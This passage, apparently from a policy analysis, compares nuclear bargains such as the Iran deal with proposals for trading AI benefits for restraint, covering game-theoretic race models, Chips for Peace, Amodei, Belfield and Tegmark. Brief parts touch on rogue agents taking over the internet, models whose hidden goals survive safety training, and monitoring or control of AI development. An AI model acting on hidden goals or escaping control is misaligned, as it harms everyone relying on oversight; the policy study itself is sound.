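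American officials answered that a general right to nuclear energy does not include a right to every technology that might supply it. They also stressed that Article IV protects only activities that conform to the promise not to seek weapons, and Iran had hidden its enrichment work from inspectors. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and UN members must obey such orders.

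The broad American claim, that members have no right to enrich, is hard to reconcile with the tolerance shown to Japan. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that a state that has concealed its plants can lose the use of the right until it restores confidence. The 2015 deal left the dispute unresolved. It let Iran enrich within the limits and said that full implementation would let Iran enjoy its treaty rights. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal but added that it set no precedent for other states.

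Iran also made the practical argument that it needed its own plant because foreign suppliers might not deliver. In 2009 American and IAEA officials proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for finished fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Lawrence reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called this a "very smart proposal". The swap fell through, and in 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent itself, saying that it needed the fuel. That explanation was plausible, but the new material also brought Iran closer to a bomb, and the table shows by how much.

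### The American withdrawal and two wars

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, despite what the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* calls Iran's "verified compliance". His administration objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough, left out its missiles and ignored its part in regional conflicts (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Critics had a fair point about the expiry dates. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that stored advanced centrifuges would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first restrictions ended. But leaving the deal in 2018 freed Iran from limits that would have lasted until the mid-2020s or later.

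Iran kept to the limits for about a year while the United States reimposed sanctions, then began to exceed the limits one at a time. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg at that level, which would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. Iran responded in July with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Britain, France and Germany used the deal's "snapback" procedure to restore UN sanctions. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. A memorandum signed on 18 June gave Iran and the United States 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but the deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief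 says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026).

The two sides remain far apart. In November, Iran's foreign ministry said it would not suspend or reduce enrichment to get a deal, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) covered an early December interview in which the foreign minister said diplomacy was still possible if Washington was sincere. A day after that report, on 7 December, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks. He added that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and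 Iran was not considering letting them into the bombed sites.

Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. The bombing damaged plants that the deal would have left standing, but outsiders now have to guess what Iran has, which inspectors could measure under the deal.

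### Making a promise expensive to break

The benefits reached North Korea too slowly to create the dependence that was supposed to restrain it. After eight years it had received oil but no electricity from the new reactors, so it had no power supply to lose. Iran received its main benefit promptly, but Washington could withdraw it just as fast.

The United States lost little at the time by leaving either deal. Lawrence argues that the Bush administration could abandon the reactors easily because allies had paid for them. Trump had even less to write off in 2018, since sanctions relief had required no American construction. A future supplier could make its promise more credible by investing its own money, which it would lose if it left. This is difficult in a democracy, because voters may see the same spending as a reward for bad behaviour. Senators made that complaint about North Korea in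 1995, and the resulting limit on funds helped delay the oil deliveries.

Both recipients also kept the means to resume their nuclear programmes. North Korea still had its spent fuel, and it tested a bomb less than four years after the oil shipments stopped. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium before sanctions ended in 2016, but it kept centrifuges in storage and people who knew how to build better ones. It was enriching uranium to 60 per cent about three years after the American withdrawal. A deal can lengthen the time a state needs to resume by removing nuclear material early, although a government that expects the other side to break the deal will want to hand over that material last.

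### What an AI supplier could take back

Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications, as the IAEA shares civilian nuclear technology. A supplier could stop selling chips, but those it had already delivered would keep working. It would have more leverage with hosted services, which it could cut off within minutes. But a new government could end access to those services with a signature, as it can with sanctions relief, so any recipient that remembered the US withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 would want a substitute ready.

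How quickly a recipient could resume depends on what it kept. If it had only switched off an unverified general agent, it could load the weights and restart within hours. If it had deleted every copy, it would have to train the agent again. If training takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish in about a month. To keep the breakout time at a year, the Iran deal's target, an agreement would have to limit the state to about 8,000 chips and lower that number whenever training became more efficient.

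Permitted work could shorten the interval here too. Dalrymple's gatekeeper starts from a frontier model, so a state that built its own gatekeeper under the rules would already have a powerful general model and might need comparatively little more training to turn it into a forbidden agent. The supplier could avoid this by keeping the model and delivering only finished, verified programs. But the recipient would then rely on the supplier for every new program, much as Iran would have relied on foreign fuel if it had given up enrichment.

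## A game-theoretic model of sharing technology to prevent a race

The United States lost little by leaving its deals with North Korea and Iran. A bargain would be more likely to last if each side always did better by keeping it than by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to look for such a bargain. In its model, a state that leads in AI shares some of its discoveries with a rival, and the rival stays out of the race for the most powerful AI.

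The paper is a preliminary draft, but Trager has since restated its main result in a journal article. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) says that formal guarantees to share benefits can induce some weaker states to drop out of the race.

### Rules of the game

Two states hold different amounts of "basic" AI knowledge, which the model counts in discoveries. The leader starts *G* discoveries ahead of the laggard. Each period of the game has four steps:

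1. Each state chooses whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident with a new system, which costs both states λ.
3. A discovery that goes beyond anything either state knew has a probability θ of being transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that ends the race.
4. The state that is ahead chooses how many of its discoveries to share.

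Ordinary discoveries are useful immediately. Each is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and α/2 to each state if both have it, so sharing halves its value to the leader. The first state to reach TAI gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Each period counts for a fraction δ of the one before.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. The laggard gets new technology without doing research, and the leader is sure to reach TAI first. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them is experimenting. Sharing stops when the leader reaches TAI.

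A "grim trigger" enforces the deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and each state does what is best for itself without a deal. No court or inspectorate can impose a penalty, so the deal holds only if both states expect to do worse without it.

### A deal that works at only one distance

In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, a state doing research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods (ν = 0.4), and one in ten of the leader's discoveries is TAI (θ = 0.1). A leader researching alone therefore takes 25 periods on average to reach TAI. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period in total (α), and failures in each state's research reduce both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period (λφ). Winning the race adds 1 a period (τ), losing it subtracts 4 (κ), and each period counts 95 per cent as much as the one before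 (δ).

In each period of the deal, the laggard expects to lose 0.25 from the leader's failures. It has a 36 per cent chance of receiving a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period, or 8.55 after discounting. It also has a 4 per cent chance of losing 76, after discounting, because the leader reaches TAI. The average is −0.25 + 3.08 − 3.04, or −0.21 a period. The deal has a 96 per cent chance of surviving each period, so its total value to the laggard is −0.21 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4.

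Solving the rest of the game gives:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The values leave out what each state will earn anyway from its existing knowledge. The leader's values apply just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

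At a gap of 1, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. At a gap of 2, both states accept the deal, although the laggard would be better off still if both stopped research altogether. The leader loses the same amount by sharing at every gap, but it has less to fear from a race the further ahead it is, so it refuses to share at a gap of 3 or more.

High stakes make this kind of deal easier to reach, which Stafford and Trager consider perhaps their most surprising result. If losing the race lowered the loser's payoff by only 1 per period, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to fear from being overtaken.

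### Hopeless laggards and the Goldilocks effect

Stafford and Trager prove that the Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a race is easiest to avoid when the leader is far ahead, holds only if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable. The effect can arise in two ways. If α is very low, a distant laggard gives up without any deal because research is no longer worthwhile. At somewhat higher values, the laggard would keep going, but the leader shares technology however far ahead it is, to avoid the laggard's accidents.

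In the worked example, a distant laggard loses 1.25 per period by doing research, including expected losses from its own failures, but has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery worth 9.5α. It therefore expects to gain from research when α exceeds about 0.33. The leader is willing to share at any distance if α is at most 0.5.

Above that value a distant leader stops sharing, and the deal holds only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This is the Goldilocks effect. Changing α and keeping the example's other numbers shows how the range shrinks:

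| Everyday value of a discovery (α) | Gaps at which the deal holds |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 or more |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 only |
| 1.1 | None |

The units are arbitrary, so nobody can look up the real value of α. But the direction of its effect is discouraging for AI, which is useful across the economy. As ordinary AI becomes more valuable, the laggard has more reason to make its own discoveries and the leader has more reason to keep its discoveries to itself. This can make a deal impossible even if TAI is no more dangerous than before.

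In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that races also gets the everyday benefits. In the ARIA thesis, by contrast, players receive the benefits only if they stay within verified systems, so larger benefits make restraint easier. Which is more accurate depends on whether verified AI can offer things that unverified AI cannot.

A real agreement would also need a way to measure the gap. Stafford and Trager leave this problem aside, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a set date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates would be easy to write, but the number of important discoveries in two years of research might vary widely.

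### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

Paying the laggard to stop racing doesn't work as a substitute for sharing technology, though it looks simpler, because the leader keeps all its discoveries and the gap grows. Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. At that point the leader could stop paying without starting a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it would go back to racing at nine behind, while it still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the leader never makes the first payment. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

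Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind and so can always go back to racing. The leader therefore always has a reason to keep its promise.

Stafford and Trager find that sharing succeeds where cash fails mainly when discoveries come quickly but TAI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect many payments before the leader is safe, so cash may be enough. In some cases, only cash works. The worked example gives no particular reason to prefer sharing, because its laggard would keep racing however far behind it fell.

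Research on nuclear bargaining gives more support to offering concessions. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, finds that a state can persuade another not to build nuclear weapons by making continuing concessions, because the recipient would start building if the concessions stopped. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political science blog post on an earlier version of the model, adds that the cost of a bomb must be low enough for the threat to build one to be believable, but high enough that the recipient would rather take the concessions.

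The two models differ because a state that could build a bomb today can still do so after its rival has built a hundred more, whereas in a race to be first, every discovery the leader makes reduces the laggard's chances. Spaniel finds a similar problem in nuclear bargaining when the weaker state's rival cannot credibly threaten a preventive war now but will be able to later. The weaker state then has to build at once or lose its bargaining power.

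A hosted service gives its provider leverage, but its recipient learns little about how the AI works. Stafford and Trager mention this kind of access as another way to compensate a laggard, and in their model it would let the gap grow just as cash does. A finished, verified program has the same drawback if it comes without the knowledge needed to make the next one. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology itself, which they consider an important question for any AI non-proliferation regime. Even if this is possible, countries may doubt that the benefits will continue once they have fallen too far behind to object.

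### Secret research and hidden discoveries

The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. Openly using what it finds would expose it, as would any failure it causes. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. But the laggard can stay honest, even though nobody can check, when TAI is many periods away or failures are likely or damaging, because the expected losses from secret research then outweigh the expected gain from winning.

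In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything. The leader therefore promises to share one discovery every *K* periods, whatever its own progress. If the leader has a run of bad luck, the laggard may catch up, leaving the leader with nothing to share. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the deal collapses. An agreement is still possible if the value and frequency of discoveries are moderate and each discovery is unlikely to be TAI.

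These results show that a deal does not always need perfect inspection. Stafford and Trager found them by computing examples and have no estimates of the real values, so it is unclear how often a deal could work without it. In each extension, only one state's activities are hidden. An AI company might also conceal a failure inside its own laboratory, which would remove one of the ways cheating comes to light in the model. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way of detecting cheating on a large scale.

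### More rivals and riskier knowledge

With more than two players, the leader may face rivals that are different distances behind it. If each rival bargained separately on the terms of the worked example, a rival one discovery behind would refuse the deal, and the leader would refuse to offer it to a rival three discoveries behind. Punishment also becomes harder. If one laggard cheats, restarting the race punishes the honest ones too, but cutting off the cheat alone works only if the others do not pass on what they receive. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that violations are easier to see when only a few laboratories are involved, though each deal still takes resources to set up and verify.

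The model depends heavily on the assumption that shared knowledge is safe. Stafford and Trager reason that the leader has already tested whatever it shares, so the laggard avoids repeating its mistakes. This is plausible for accidents but much less so for misuse. A tool for finding security holes may work perfectly for the leader and still become more dangerous when a second government has it.

The deal in the worked example would fail if sharing added much risk. For each discovery the leader makes, its research causes each state an expected loss of 0.625 from failures. If using a shared discovery added more than about a quarter of that loss, the leader would stop sharing at a gap of 2, and no gap would suit both states.

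In other models, a leader has reasons to be careful about sharing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Sharing that closed the gap could therefore remove this restraint. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between arms and production, and finds that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology.

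A verified AI system fits the assumption better than most AI, because its proof rules out certain kinds of harm. But the proof covers only the system itself, not what the recipient may learn from it and apply to unverified work.

### When the leader has to stop too

The leader in the model keeps pursuing TAI and shares technology so that it can get there without competition, which makes the deal one-sided. Stafford and Trager present the NPT as a real case of such a bargain. They argue that the superpowers agreed to help other states with civilian nuclear technology because several were close enough to building a bomb to pose a threat. But the superpowers already had the bomb when they made the offer, whereas the model's leader stops sharing once it has TAI. Some other motive, such as keeping more states from getting the bomb, must explain why nuclear sharing continued.

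If every party had to give up unverified general agents, the leader would lose its main reason to share. In the worked example, suppose both states stopped research at a gap of 2. Both would then get 0, which is better for the laggard than either the deal or a race, but the leader would be giving up a race worth about 25 to it. Even a leader far ahead would agree to stop only if its payoff from TAI were about −3 a period instead of 1. The model also puts useful discoveries and TAI on the same path, so a leader that stopped would have nothing new to share. Dalrymple's proposal would need two separate paths, with verified research continuing after work on unverified agents had ended.

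Mutual restraint therefore requires the leader to fear its own AI as well as its rival's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Once either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. As in Stafford and Trager's model, the punishment for breaking an agreement to pace can be a permanent race.

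In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Pacing can then be stable if the risk is at least (1 − *g*)*m*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development, and *m* is how fast profits grow if both firms race. If safety research moves at half the top speed and racing would raise profits by 4 per cent a year, the risk has to be at least 2 per cent a year. A race is also stable at that level, so the firms still have to trust each other.

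Hidden progress is a bigger problem when the leader has promised to stop, because it breaks the promise. In Stafford and Trager's model, secret progress toward TAI matters less because the laggard has already conceded TAI to the leader. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, intermediate levels of risk support pacing only if the delay is short. Governments have little experience with promises to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

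High stakes make restraint harder, however, when both sides must hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing the winner's prize makes rivals less eager to deploy first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that two states can more easily agree to pause work on superintelligence if winning brings a smaller advantage. A promise to share the eventual gains from AI could therefore make a mutual pause easier to agree on, but in Stafford and Trager's example it could leave the leader with too little reason to share technology in return for its rival's restraint.

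Roussel and colleagues also identify a situation in which the leader would pause but the laggard would race, hoping to overtake it. Shared technology might help here by giving the laggard something to lose if it raced. The leader would have to keep producing verified systems that the laggard wanted, without appearing to use its own pause as cover for further work on agents.

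## American-led AI offers modelled on Atoms for Peace

A government that wants a rival to show restraint has to offer it something specific. In 2024, three writers each drew on the nuclear bargain to set out what the United States and its allies might offer in AI.

### What the three plans offer

In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), formerly of OpenAI, takes Eisenhower's speech as his starting point and proposes a group of countries that would each regulate frontier AI at home. Members would also help keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. In return, the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.

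Regulators would test models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a model could not add meaningfully to a large-scale risk, each country would deal with it under its own law. A central organisation would write the standards, but O'Keefe leaves enforcement to governments because he doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review each other, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

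The benefits might include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they get, since some people in the Global South feel that IAEA aid fell short of what was promised. He also insists that a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips or model weights, a condition that Canada's reactor in India would not have met. He says much less about the risk that the supplier withdraws, which is what a government that remembers the Iran deal would worry about.

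Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more confrontational plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and deny its adversaries the hardware to keep up. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. He hopes that as more countries joined, even the adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain.

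The benefits on offer could be very large. Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and his "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world. At that rate, an income of $2,000 per person, his figure for sub-Saharan Africa, would pass $12,000 in ten years. But the condition for receiving these benefits is political and does not depend on AI safety. A friendly democracy could meet it while building unverified general agents of its own, whereas an adversary would have to stop competing however safe its systems were.

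Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would use AI chips as the reward in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Its members would sell large numbers of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The NPT already makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards. Belfield thinks a small group of suppliers could enforce the rule, because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

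He also thinks a cutoff would hurt, because companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive. This makes chips a little like reactor fuel, but only for a country that wants to stay at the frontier. Suppose chips double in speed every two years. After four years without new ones, a country would need four times as many chips as its rivals to match them, but it could still run its old models as fast as before. A cutoff would therefore do little harm to a government content with one dangerous agent.

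| Plan | Benefit | Condition | Enforcement | The supplier's own frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Keefe | Access to models, computing capacity, training, cash | Safety regulation and help with export controls | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | Continues under the shared safety standards |
| Amodei | A share in medical and economic gains | Support for the coalition; adversaries stop competing | Military superiority and denial of chips | Speeds up |
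| Belfield | The most advanced chips | Safeguards checked by an international agency | No further chips | Continues under regulation, perhaps in a joint project with allies |

None of the three would require the supplier to give up unverified general agents. Belfield's joint project, which he compares to the F-35 fighter programme, might even build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people.

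### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that if the democracies race to build it, China will race too and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser. On this view, the coalition cannot offer other countries safety, because the AI it is rushing to build would endanger both.

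Tegmark argues that developers mostly train language models not to *say* harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, code tools and other software, and thinks researchers have hardly begun working out how to control such a system. These are good reasons to doubt that control will arrive in time, but they don't establish his stronger claim that rapid scaling is "overwhelmingly likely" to produce AGI before we can control it.

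Tegmark instead proposes that countries go ahead with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. The result would resemble Dalrymple's restriction, but countries would not need to be offered anything in return, because Tegmark thinks governments would adopt the standards out of self-interest. He also thinks AGI would add little for now to what tools can provide. If so, tool AI would provide well over the 51 per cent of AI's full value at which permanent restraint becomes stable in Dalrymple's model.

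The best answer to Tegmark is that others might not stop even if the democracies do. An authoritarian government could then build AGI. It would face the same danger of losing control, and if it kept control, it might make its rule permanent. A commenter on Tegmark's essay saw this as the crux, guessing that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent and the risk of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody prevents it, at 50 to 75 per cent.

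On the figures least favourable to racing, a coalition that raced and won would have a 75 per cent chance of a free future and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it stood aside, it would have an even chance of a free or an authoritarian future. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, racing is better when the authoritarian future is worth less than half as much as the free one. If the risk of catastrophe were 60 per cent, standing aside would be better even if the authoritarian future were also worth nothing. The calculation assumes that the coalition would win the race, which favours racing, and that the rival would never lose control of its own AI, which favours standing aside.

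This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but Tegmark wants both sides to stop. He relies on China seeing the danger for itself. If Beijing thinks it can control AGI, self-interest will lead it to race, and a benefit it could lose by racing might then help restrain it. Amodei's plan includes such a benefit, but China would probably accept it only after the coalition had moved well ahead. Until then the coalition would be building the systems that Tegmark fears. A large lead might give it time to slow down and make them safe, but only if its rivals had not sped up in response.

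### Why the supplier would have to stop too

The countries that offered civilian nuclear technology in 1968 kept their own bombs, which they believed protected them and their allies. An AI agent that its owner cannot control protects nobody, and a serious accident with one could harm people everywhere.

If ten developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a global catastrophe every year, their combined risk is about 9.6 per cent a year. A bargain that stops seven of them but leaves the supplier's three running would still leave a risk of about 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over ten years. The supplier's agents are also likely to be the most capable, so they could account for a larger share of the danger than this example assumes. A country that gave up its agents under such a deal would still be exposed to the risk from everyone else's.

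The shared danger gives a supplier a new reason to hold friends and rivals to the same standard. Washington could overlook a friendly state's nuclear ambitions when other interests seemed more important, but an AI accident in a friendly state could harm Americans as much as one in China. The supplier therefore has a reason to offer benefits in exchange for restraint even to states with which it has no quarrel.

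However, the supplier would have to give up far more than the United States did under Atoms for Peace. Every state that renounced the bomb helped to preserve the American nuclear advantage, but a ban on unverified agents would remove the supplier's advantage in AI, along with products that companies expect to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public and that it claims a potential market of $30 trillion. A supplier would accept such a loss only if it feared its own agents, or if verified systems could earn enough to replace much of the lost income.

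Even a supplier that wanted to stop might have trouble proving it. O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies do most frontier AI development and governments regulate them honestly. He concedes that a government may go easy on its national champions, and that getting governments to restrain their own AI projects will be even harder.

Belfield suggests "multiparty control", under which the chips for a large training run would start work only after several parties had approved the run cryptographically. He intends this to make smuggled chips useless, but the same mechanism could let other countries veto an American training run. That would give them leverage over the supplier, which none of the three plans provides. An American government would be reluctant to accept a foreign veto, and O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such hardware would resist a determined state.

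### Who gets paid, and who thinks it fair

An AI bargain would avoid the most resented feature of the NPT if the supplier had to follow the same rule as everyone else. Belfield expects that his own plan would not avoid it. He accepts that critics may call the plan arrogant and say it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He argues in its defence that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. That makes the agreement better than the controls, but a country that never agreed to the controls may not regard a way out of them as a benefit.

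Some American advice would increase the suspicion. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It also advised building data centres with Gulf partners under safeguards to keep those partners from overtaking the United States. Both recommendations make sense for a country that wants to stay ahead, but a recipient could reasonably conclude that the benefits were meant to keep it dependent. The Peace Research Center Prague instead recommends a global, pluralistic approach that would play down even talk of continued American leadership.

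Even under an equal rule, the supplier would be better placed to resume training agents. A supplier that stopped would still have its chips, engineers and older models, and might be able to resume within weeks, while a recipient that had only ever received finished programs might need years to start. The supplier could narrow this gap by putting some of its chips under joint control or by sharing more of its knowledge, though the knowledge would also help a recipient that later decided to cheat.

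The plans also direct most of the benefits to countries that have little to give up. Belfield thinks frontier rules could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies, and few of the poorer countries O'Keefe wants to help could train a frontier model. Sharing benefits with them would not persuade China to stop, but it could still be worthwhile because it would make the agreement more legitimate and discourage countries from becoming "compute havens", where companies could train models without oversight.

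Cheap access to American models is unlikely to be enough to persuade a government to give up its own frontier AI, because it would want some say in what happened to everyone else's. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and Amodei's coalition would try to isolate its adversaries first. O'Keefe leaves open who could join Chips for Peace, and warns that it would be seriously weakened if China developed its own chip industry and could not join.

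### No weapons-grade AI

A more basic difficulty, raised by Hatz and her co-author, is that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5 per cent or 90 per cent, and the result doesn't depend on who owns it. But an AI model can become more dangerous after delivery if somebody retrains it or connects it to the kind of tools Tegmark describes. A model that fails to break into a network on its own may succeed once it can write code, run it and keep a record of what went wrong.

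Belfield finds the comparison between AI training and enrichment "highly suggestive", since both need an input that is hard to make and that governments could control. Regulators have also used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for extra scrutiny. But this threshold measures only computation, so a well-designed model below it might be more dangerous than a poorly designed one above it. O'Keefe accepts that chips are an imperfect counterpart to highly enriched uranium because they have many more harmless uses.

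Hatz and her co-author see two further problems. Competitive pressure makes it hard to believe leading countries and companies when they promise to put safety first, and restricting chips could deepen the division between rival blocs and provoke the race that the restrictions were meant to prevent. Their if-then commitments would shift attention from hardware to capabilities. If tests showed that a model could attack a power grid without human help, for example, its developer would have to stop training it or keep it in a facility that foreign spies cannot penetrate. The idea began as a policy for companies. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace mostly encouraged them to adopt such commitments voluntarily, in the hope of an enforceable system later.

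This arrangement has advantages as a bargain between states. The benefit is permission to keep developing AI, so no supplier has to deliver it or can take it away. The same trigger can apply to every state, including the leader. But the sacrifice comes all at once, when a state has to stop using something very valuable that it has just built. Without compensation at that point, the state has a strong reason to dispute the test. Other members could promise in advance to provide verified systems to any state that had to stop, which would combine the two approaches.

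If-then commitments also differ from Dalrymple's proposal in letting development continue when a test finds nothing, even if the test was poor. Dalrymple's proposal would keep a system off if the search for a proof failed, even if the system was safe. If-then commitments are far easier for companies to accept, but they rely on testers finding the danger before anybody else does. Belfield prefers to use computing power as an early warning because, he notes, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it.

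Regulators can combine the two methods by using computing power to choose which models to test and the test results to decide what to do next. O'Keefe's plan already does much of this, since he would monitor the biggest users of cloud computing and then restrict models according to their capabilities. He therefore differs from Hatz and her co-author mainly over export controls.

### What AI companies promised in 2026

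On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet. His position had moved towards Tegmark's since 2024, when he wanted the democracies to scale quickly.

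Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's systems as employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz's report mentions nothing that those governments would receive in return, whereas the 2024 proposal had combined benefits with pressure. The pressure continued, with Anthropic's policy chief calling the same day for Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

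Critics questioned Amodei's motive. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to set, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A uniform slowdown would protect the leader, because if every company worked at half speed, a rival six months behind would need a year to reach the leader's present position. This explains why a rival company or country would want somebody else to set the pace, though it does not show that Amodei's fears were insincere. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described putting the agreement into practice as the harder part. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary actions.

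AI companies and President Trump then signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) recounts in *What's In A Name?*. The title covers more than superhuman systems, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

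Neither the calls for a slowdown nor these commitments trade benefits for restraint. The companies that called for a slowdown proposed to restrain themselves and each other, but offered other countries nothing for joining them. The accord's deadlines concern how companies supervise their work, and a company could meet them while training a more capable unverified agent. The auditors could still become useful to a later bargain if they learned to check whether a company had stopped. Their checks would reassure another government only if they answered to someone other than the company that hired them.

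## The United Arab Emirates: reactors without enrichment, and imported AI chips

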